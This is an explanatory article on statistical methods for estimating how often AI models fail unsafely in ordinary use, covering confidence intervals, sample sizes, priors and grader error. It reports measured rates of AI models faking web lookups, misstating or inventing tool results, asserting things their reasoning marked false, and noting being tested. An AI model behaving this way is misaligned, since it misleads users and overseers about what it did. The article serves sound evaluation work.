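# Estimating how often AI models fail unsafely in ordinary use

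## What a natural failure rate is

The natural failure rate of an AI model is the share of ordinary uses in which the model shows a specified unsafe behavior, when nobody has designed the input to cause it. The behavior might be encouraging a user's delusion, claiming to have run a web search that never took place, or deleting files the user wanted to keep. The rate depends on whether uses are counted by reply, conversation, task or person.

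For large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, these rates are often small. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI and found that GPT-5.4 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up ("calculator hacking") in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality.

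Developers want to know such numbers before they release a model, but the usual test sets are too small to provide them. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts.

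### Definition

The idea predates language models. Engineers who assess software reliability describe a program's use with an "operational profile", a list of the demands that users make on it and how often they make each one. The probability of failure is the total frequency of the demands on which the program fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to chat assistants. A conventional program in a fixed state gives the same response to the same input every time, so it either always fails on a given demand or never does. But a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next.

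Each context therefore needs a probability of its own, and the natural failure rate R is an average of those probabilities:

R = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Here x is a context, meaning everything the model receives before it replies: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the latest message, and any documents or tool results. D is the deployment distribution, and D(x) is the frequency of context x in real use. The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled reply to x shows the behavior. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk. If 2% of messages ask for medical advice, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those and on nothing else, then R is 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000.

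The rate therefore depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Zhao gives an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A weighted average gives an error rate of about 27% for users who ask the two kinds of question equally often, and about 13% for users who ask nine of the easier kind for every one of the harder. Safety failures also vary with the mix of uses. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones, so a product's overall rate could rise if it drew more of those conversations, even if the model stayed the same.

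A count of known weaknesses also can't substitute for a failure rate, because some weaknesses cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that each caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes trouble every five years would prevent 0.2.

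### Two sources of rarity

A rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in quite different ways. Here are two invented cases.

In the rare-prompt case, the model is unsafe only in one unusual kind of context, such as a pasted medical form with an odd layout. This context makes up one message in 90,000, and the model mishandles it nine times in ten, so the failure rate is 1/90,000 × 0.9, or 1 in 100,000.

In the common-prompt case, half of all messages are ordinary requests for advice, and the model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing something dangerous on each. The failure rate is 0.5 × 1/50,000, again 1 in 100,000.

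An evaluator who draws a million messages at random from real traffic, with one reply to each, should expect about ten failures in either case. When a sample that large is out of reach, the two cases require different methods. One or two replies to the odd medical form will expose the problem, but only if the form is in the sample. The evaluator therefore needs to test many different real contexts, or use a statistical method that extrapolates from tested prompts to untested ones. For the advice requests, any handful of typical prompts will do, but each needs tens of thousands of replies before a failure is likely to appear. The evaluator needs to sample many replies to the same prompt, or make the rare reply more frequent and then correct the estimate for that change.

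Jones and colleagues define "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose per-prompt probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, the behavior frequency is 1 in 90,000 in the rare-prompt case and zero in the common-prompt case, even though users of the two products would encounter the same number of failures.

Real models do have small but nonzero per-prompt probabilities of failure. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording, to several open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single reply to each request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. These are not natural failure rates, since few people send such requests. They also found that the two kinds of rarity are harder to separate than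 the invented cases suggest. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply at about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%. An evaluator who tried only the original wording would conclude that the topic was very low risk however it was phrased, when much of the risk comes from particular phrasings.

### The unit of count

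Suppose 1,000 people each hold ten conversations with an assistant in one week, and each conversation contains five replies. Twenty of the replies are unsafe. They occur in eight conversations, held by four people.

| Unit | Total | With a failure | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply (assistant turn) | 50,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Conversation | 10,000 | 8 | 80 |
| User, per week | 1,000 | 4 | 400 |

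The same events give rates that differ tenfold depending on the unit. The unit has a similar effect in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. Those percentages describe the users' state, not the model's mistakes.

Converting a failure rate from one unit to another by formula requires knowing how failures cluster. If the unsafe replies in the table had been independent, a five-reply conversation would have had a risk of about 200 in 100,000, nearly five times that of a single reply. The actual figure is 80 because the failures clustered. Clustering is expected, since an early bad reply stays in the conversation and shapes later ones, and the same person tends to come back with the same problem. It also makes a sample less informative.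 Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

Which unit to use depends on the harm. A single reply is the easiest to sample and label, and Williams and colleagues count replies. Some harms only become visible over a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, where any single reply might not look alarming. For an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, the natural unit is usually the task, and the evaluator has to decide where a task starts and ends. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute, the evaluator must decide in advance whether it counts as a failure if the customer abandons the dispute or the assistant hands it to a human.

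### Sampling and red-teaming

Most safety testing does not sample from ordinary use. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. Software engineers have long distinguished searching for failures from estimating how often they occur in ordinary use, and Zhao compares the two to driving practice and the driving test. During driving practice, the instructor has the learner repeat the manoeuvres they do badly, to find and fix weaknesses. In the test, the examiner assesses how the learner drives under conditions like those on the road.

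Unlike many random samples, a successful search proves that the failure is possible and records an input that developers can use to study and repair it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that one reproduced harmful output is evidence about whether a model can produce it at all, while a clean test result is almost no evidence about this if the output is rare.

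The search replaces D(x), the mix of contexts that users bring, with a mix chosen because it causes trouble, so the resulting percentage depends on the searcher's skill, budget and stopping point. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as successful, estimates a probability over a distribution of attacks and harmful goals that the testers have specified or, often, failed to specify. OpenAI's mental-health figures show how much a failure rate on selected cases can differ from the rate in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 at 91% compliant with the desired behavior, a failure rate of 9%. OpenAI also estimated that only 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal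 thinking or intent. If the model had mishandled every one of those messages, the rate of such failures over all messages would still have been 0.05%. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard cases do not represent average traffic.

Stress tests are better than natural failure rates when a developer needs to know whether a failure can happen and would act on a single example. A natural failure rate counts every instance equally, however severe, and the worst outcomes may be too rare to appear in any practical sample. Williams and colleagues, who argue for realistic sampling, concede this. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A model with new tools may also fail in ways that no past conversation could provoke. The definition of a natural failure rate also excludes attackers,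 who are the main concern for some harms. A model that rarely fails on weapons questions in ordinary use may still give way to a determined expert.

However, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that when catastrophic inputs are rare enough, a red team may never find one, and that finding none leaves their probability unknown. The essay suggests treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, with some small chance of success on each attempt. Evaluators can then estimate that chance as they would any other rate. They can also use the search results to estimate the natural rate if they know how much more often a type of context appears in the test than in real use, and reweight the results accordingly.

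### From a rate to a number of failures

Small rates matter because of volume. If a model handles n uses and each has probability p of failure, the expected number of failures is n × p. The probability of at least one, if the uses are independent, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is one million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Angell and colleagues use these figures in a footnote but treat the expected number and the probability of at least one failure as equal, which is approximately true only when n × p is well below one. Over a week, the expected number is seven and the probability of at least one failure exceeds 99.9%.

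At one failure in 100,000, the same product would have ten failures a day, and a day without any would occur about once every 60 years. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of calculator hacking that would produce about 352 instances in every million replies.

The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they cluster, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure works only if they don't. If the one-in-a-million failures always came in groups of four within a conversation, the average would still be one a day, but only about 22% of days would have any.

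### The evaluator's tasks in order

An estimate begins with a written statement of what counts as a failure, the unit in which failures are counted, and the users it covers. Zhao gives a hypothetical example for a customer-service assistant, in which a version is accepted only if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Without this level of detail, two careful teams can measure different things and report them under the same name.

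Next the evaluator needs realistic contexts, which supply D(x). These may come from an earlier model's logs, public collections of conversations, or a limited release. The new model must reply to them under conditions close to those of the real product, including its tools. A grader, either a person or another model, then labels whether each output shows the behavior. This is hard when nearly every output is fine, because even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true failures. The evaluator uses the labels to compute a rate and its range of uncertainty, either by counting failures or, when they are too rare to count, by one of the methods that use p(x).

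The last task comes after release, when live traffic from real users replaces the sample. Williams and colleagues fix their grading procedure before release and run it unchanged on the new model's traffic, so a change in the definition of failure cannot explain a gap between forecast and outcome.

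## Counting failures in a random sample

The most direct way to estimate a natural failure rate is to draw uses at random, label each one and count the failures. If an evaluator draws n trajectories (full records of single interactions, with their messages, reasoning and tool calls) and k of them show the unsafe behavior, the estimate is k/n. The method requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of why it fails. However, evaluators must label many trajectories to measure a rare behavior precisely, because precision depends on the number of failures in the sample.

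### The estimate and its interval

Suppose 3 replies out of 100,000 are unsafe. The estimate is 3 per 100,000, but a second sample of the same size could easily contain none, or seven. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook procedure treats the possible counts as if they followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

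k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

For 3 failures in 100,000, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, although a rate can't be negative. For no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never fails.

The bell curve is smooth and symmetrical, while small counts change in whole steps and can't fall below zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains a true rate of 0.005. The figure climbs slowly to 94.5% as the sample size, n, grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. Samples with exactly one failure, about 15% of samples of that size, cause the drop. Their upper limit is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.005 when n reaches 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

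If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the same drop comes at about 296,000 samples, because the expected number of failures is again about three. A large sample therefore doesn't prevent the drop. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and accepts it for tests with thousands. But the true success rates in its main simulations were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few of them were close to those seen with rare safety failures. When failures are rare, the evaluator should use k rather than n to judge whether the approximation is safe.

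The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. If a sample contains k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of containing k or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing k or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

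The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over possible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the sample. The Jeffreys prior is the distribution Beta(½, ½), the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. These are the 95% intervals for a sample of 100,000, in failures per 100,000:

| Failures found | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
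|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 | 82 to 121 |

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too wide and prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the normal approximation. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. These intervals are good choices for a forecast, where errors in either direction matter equally. Before a release, underestimating the rate of a dangerous failure is the worse mistake, so Clopper-Pearson's guarantee is probably worth the extra width.

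The mean of the Jeffreys distribution is (k + ½)/(n + 1). Williams and colleagues use it as a smoothed estimate because they compare forecasts with outcomes by dividing one by the other, which a forecast of zero would make impossible. When k is zero, the smoothed estimate depends only on the sample size. It is 0.5 per 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 replies and 50 per 100,000 for a sample of 1,000. The second figure is higher than the rate they measured in GPT-5.4's real traffic for 14 of their 20 behaviors.

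### When no failures appear

An evaluator who finds no failures can still put an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean samples the bound is 3 per 100,000, or 0.003%, provided the grader would have recognised a failure. (The table gives 3.7 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

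The same arithmetic gives the chance that a sample will include a failure of known frequency. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They noted that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. They also wrote that the sample let them estimate rates as low as 0.001%, which is one event in 100,000. But an estimate based on one event is very imprecise. Its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per 100,000, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower.

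Williams and colleagues imagine a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is roughly 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes an expected count of three, which requires 30 million conversations. Their entire study used about 1.3 million. If a sample of one million contained no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per million, thirty times the true rate.

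A single failure may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of misbehavior. Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for unknown problems would find any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which left a 0.5% chance for each. A type with an expected count of 20 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, that count corresponds to a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three, which assumes that one example is enough, would have given 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring ten examples meant that a search of 700,000 conversations could detect failures only about as rare as those detectable in 100,000 conversations when one example is enough.

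Evaluators also have to set the sample size in advance. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 samples with no failures, or 474,000 with one. An evaluator who plans for 300,000, finds one failure and then continues to 474,000 gives the model a second chance to pass. A model whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

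### How many samples an estimate needs

In repeated samples, the number of failures has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np). The standard error as a fraction of the rate, called the relative standard error, is therefore about

1/√(np)

A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected failures. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that means a million samples, and at one in 100,000, ten million. The 95% interval then extends about 20% on either side of the estimate. An evaluator who can tolerate an error of a factor of two needs only about ten failures, or 100,000 samples at a rate of one in 10,000.

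A random sample gives a smaller relative error for common behaviors than for rare ones. In GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 322.3 cases per 100,000 replies in which the model presented something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it was not, and 2.2 per 100,000 in which its reasoning mentioned being in a test. At those rates, 700,000 replies would contain about 2,260 cases of the first behavior, with a relative standard error of 2%, and about 15 of the second, with a relative standard error of 25%.

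Evaluators who run short of real contexts can sample several replies to each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much this helps. With K replies to each of n contexts, the variance of the estimate is

(V + W/K)/n

V is the variance of the failure probability across contexts, and W is the average variance among replies to the same context. Sampling more replies per context reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate.

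In the invented common-prompt case from the previous section, where half of all messages carry a 1 in 50,000 risk, nearly all the variance is in W, so ten replies to each of 100,000 contexts are as good as one reply to each of a million. In the rare-prompt case, where the model mishandles one odd medical form nine times in ten, 90% of the variance is in V, and the same design would give about nine times the variance of one reply to each of a million contexts. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should spend the budget on new contexts.

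### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is worse than the old one, which takes more data than estimating either rate alone. For two independent samples of equal size, the number needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). To distinguish 10 failures per 100,000 from 15, the evaluator needs

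7.84 × 0.00025/0.00005² = 784,000 samples per model.

Larger changes take far fewer replies to detect. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies, and harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4. By this formula, an evaluator would need about 100,000 replies per model to detect a rise the size of the one in hateful content, and 1.7 million for the one in harassment.

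Miller gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference in test scores, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is reasonable for scores near the middle of the range. But with 1,000 replies per model and a starting rate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the failure rate would have to rise about 80-fold for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

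Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, so that the difficulty of the questions partly cancels out. For rare failures, how much this reduces the variance of the difference depends on whether the models fail on the same prompts. If medical forms are rare in the sample and each model mishandles nine in ten of them, pairing cuts the variance by a factor of ten, since the models disagree only on the few forms that just one of them gets right. But if the failures are rare replies to ordinary requests, the two models almost never fail on the same prompt, and pairing barely reduces the variance.

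### Related samples

These calculations assume that the sampled units are independent, which turns from the same conversation are not. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns from each conversation, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that another turn in the conversation fails, given that one has. With ten turns per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A million turns then contain about as much information as 357,000 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one the simple formula gives.

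The size of this correction varies a lot. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error increased by 10%.

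For rare failures, Miller's correction has a simple approximate form. The evaluator counts the failures in each group, squares those counts, adds them up and takes the square root. The previous section's example had 20 unsafe replies among 50,000, in eight conversations held by four people. Suppose four of the conversations had two unsafe replies each and four had three, and each person had five in total. The standard error of the count is then:

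- √20 = 4.5 if the replies are independent
- √(4 × 2² + 4 × 3²) = 7.2 if they are related within conversations
- √(4 × 5²) = 10 if they are related within users.

The estimated rate is 40 per 100,000 in each case, but its standard error ranges from 9 to 20. Even the standard error of 20 is unreliable, because it is based on four people. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

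A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious approach is to apply the rule of three to the number of users. If 1,000 users go a week without a failure, the evaluator can put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the share of users affected per week, however many replies they received.

The simplest way to avoid dependence between replies from the same user is to draw at most one reply per user. This gives heavy users too little weight, so the evaluator has to weight each reply by how much its user uses the product, which makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Replies from different users can also still be correlated, because conversations from the same week share that week's news and product settings.

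### Limits in aviation and self-driving cars

Engineers in other fields encountered these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, with reliability targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

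Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the limit, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. The system then fails only when most versions fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny estimate, but it is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing this at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing. An AI developer makes the same assumption when multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of failures that a safety filter misses, but the unusual inputs that confuse the model may also confuse the filter.

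In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

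Chat assistants are easier to test than flight software because a developer can generate millions of replies in parallel. Thirty million replies would be expensive but possible, while 340,000 years of flight software testing is impossible. Real contexts and reliable labels are harder to get than replies, and testing agents also requires realistic tools and enough time to run long tasks. Faster estimators can reduce the number of replies needed, but they require additional assumptions.

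Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), found that if an evaluator begins with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a model with 100,000 clean test replies has about a 50% chance of giving another 100,000 without a failure. In a product that produces a million replies a day, the model has about a 9% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

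### Using prior evidence

Evaluators usually have some evidence about a model's failure rate before they draw a sample. They may have tested an earlier model, or know that the developer trained the new one to avoid the behavior. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in the prior, and so support a smaller upper bound on the failure rate from the same sample.

The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, which acts roughly like an earlier test with a failures and b successes. After k failures in n new samples, the distribution becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The table below gives 95% upper bounds, in failures per 100,000, for three priors and two possible results from a test of 100,000 replies.

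| Prior | Bound before the test | After no failures | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 95,000 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Beta(1, 100,000) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Beta(1, 1,000,000) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

With the strongest prior, a clean test supports a bound of 0.27, eleven times lower than with the flat prior. But the bound was already 0.30 before the test, so the 100,000 new replies lowered it by only 9%. Littlewood and Strigini argued, about ultra-reliable software, that an evaluator can be very confident after a feasible amount of testing only if they were nearly that confident before it.

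A strong prior can also keep the estimate too low when the test finds failures. With the strongest prior, the upper bound after three failures is 0.70 per 100,000, although the sample contained 3 per 100,000. If that prior were right, a sample would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing three or more failures, so a sensible evaluator would stop trusting the prior. A single Beta distribution doesn't allow for this, so the evaluator could instead use a mixture, with 90% of the weight on the strongest prior and 10% on a much weaker one with an average rate of 1 in 10,000. The upper bound is then 0.29 per 100,000 after a test with no failures, and the average estimate after three failures is 3.4 per 100,000. The mixture responds properly to failures, but the low bound after a test with no failures still comes almost entirely from the prior.

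Even a choice between priors meant to express ignorance can matter. The flat prior gives the 9% chance of a failure-free first day, while the Jeffreys prior gives 30% from the same 100,000 clean replies.

Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors throughout, and warn that informative ones can be arbitrary and introduce bias. The most obvious source of a better prior is the previous model's record, but failure rates can change sharply between models. Williams and colleagues report that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies, and the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6. An evaluator can allow for such changes by discounting old evidence. Counting each of a million clean replies from the old model as a tenth of a reply gives the middle row of the table, with a bound of 1.5 per 100,000 after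 a clean test. Counting them in full gives 0.27, and ignoring them gives 3.0. The evaluator can't determine from the new sample which discount is right. Sometimes the old record would be misleading. According to Sheahan and Carroll, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a clean record from GPT-5 would have made an evaluator too confident that the next model was free of it.

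## Labelling rare failures correctly

The intervals in the previous section assume that every label is right. People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so evaluators usually have another language model label them. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can wrongly flag more replies than there are real failures.

### How false alarms outnumber failures

Three measures describe a grader's performance:

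- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are real failures.

Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. On average, 100,000 replies divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
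|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 50 | 99,940 | 99,990 |
| Total | 58 | 99,942 | 100,000 |

Only 8 of the 58 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14%. Reporting the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate failures almost sixfold. The grader's overall accuracy of 99.95% does not reveal this problem, and a grader that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

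Positive predictive value depends on how common the failures are. If the model failed in 1% of replies, then in every 100,000 replies the same grader would flag 800 real failures and about 50 acceptable replies, so 94% of its flags would be correct. A developer who tests a grader on a set full of failures can therefore become far too confident in its flags on ordinary traffic.

False alarms also make changes in the true failure rate harder to detect. If that rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the flag rate would rise by only 14%, from 58 to 66. False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders on simulated replies and on real traffic, and they caution that their rates come from a measurement procedure that may be imperfect. With the grader in the example, the forecast and the outcome could both be 58 per 100,000 when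 the true rate was 10.

In GPT-5.4's traffic, their graders flagged most behaviors at rates below 50 per 100,000. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so for those behaviors the graders must have been more specific than the one in the example. Reasoning that mentions being in a test was flagged at a rate of 2.2 per 100,000, which implies a specificity of at least about 99.998% in that sample. But we can't tell from the flag rate how many of the flags were real.

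### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that evaluators now apply to AI graders. It starts from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

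In the example, this is (0.00058 + 0.9995 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.00008/0.7995, or 10 per 100,000, which is correct.

The correction works well when the measured behavior is common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on 1,000 test answers, with 200 human-labelled answers to measure its error rates. At all but a few true rates between 0 and 100%, 95% intervals from the raw judgments almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time across the full range.

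When failures are rare, a tiny error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. Suppose the evaluator believes that specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.94%. The grader then raises 60 false alarms per 100,000 instead of 50, the flag rate is 68 per 100,000, and the corrected estimate is about 22, more than double the true rate of 10. If specificity is really 99.96%, the flag rate is 48 and the corrected estimate is negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity is really 70% instead of 80%, the estimate falls only from 10 to 8.8.

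Evaluators rarely know specificity this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, then corrected the results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The model had correctly labelled 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. When it labelled less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study set the corrected estimate to zero. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

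In the running example, 10,000 replies that humans had labelled acceptable would produce only about five false alarms. The resulting uncertainty about specificity would give the corrected estimate a standard error of 28 per 100,000, nearly three times the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 1 per 100,000 would take about 8 million labels.

The correction also fails when nothing is flagged, because the Rogan-Gladen estimate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, mostly of quality, such as losing track of the customer's cart. The gate missed them partly because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks and ignored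 the grader's scores. The grader's instructions were also at fault, since they had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed. In a later set of conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about cart or order-confirmation problems and filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

### Error rates that change between models

A grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the replies. This is a problem for developers who measure the error rates once and reuse them for each new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this practice with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on an academic test with known answers. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct.

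In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments from Mistral Large, the judge, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. When the error rates were measured separately for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

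Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model before trusting a correction, because bias from mismatched error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. When grading the biology answers, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's. The check is useful for common behaviors but much too coarse for rare ones. The grader in the running example has a J of 0.80, higher than any in Fiedler's study, and lowering its specificity from 99.95% to 99.94% barely changes J. But if its specificity differed by that much between an old model and a new one, two equally safe models would have corrected rates of 10 and 22 per 100,000.

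### A second grader for the flags

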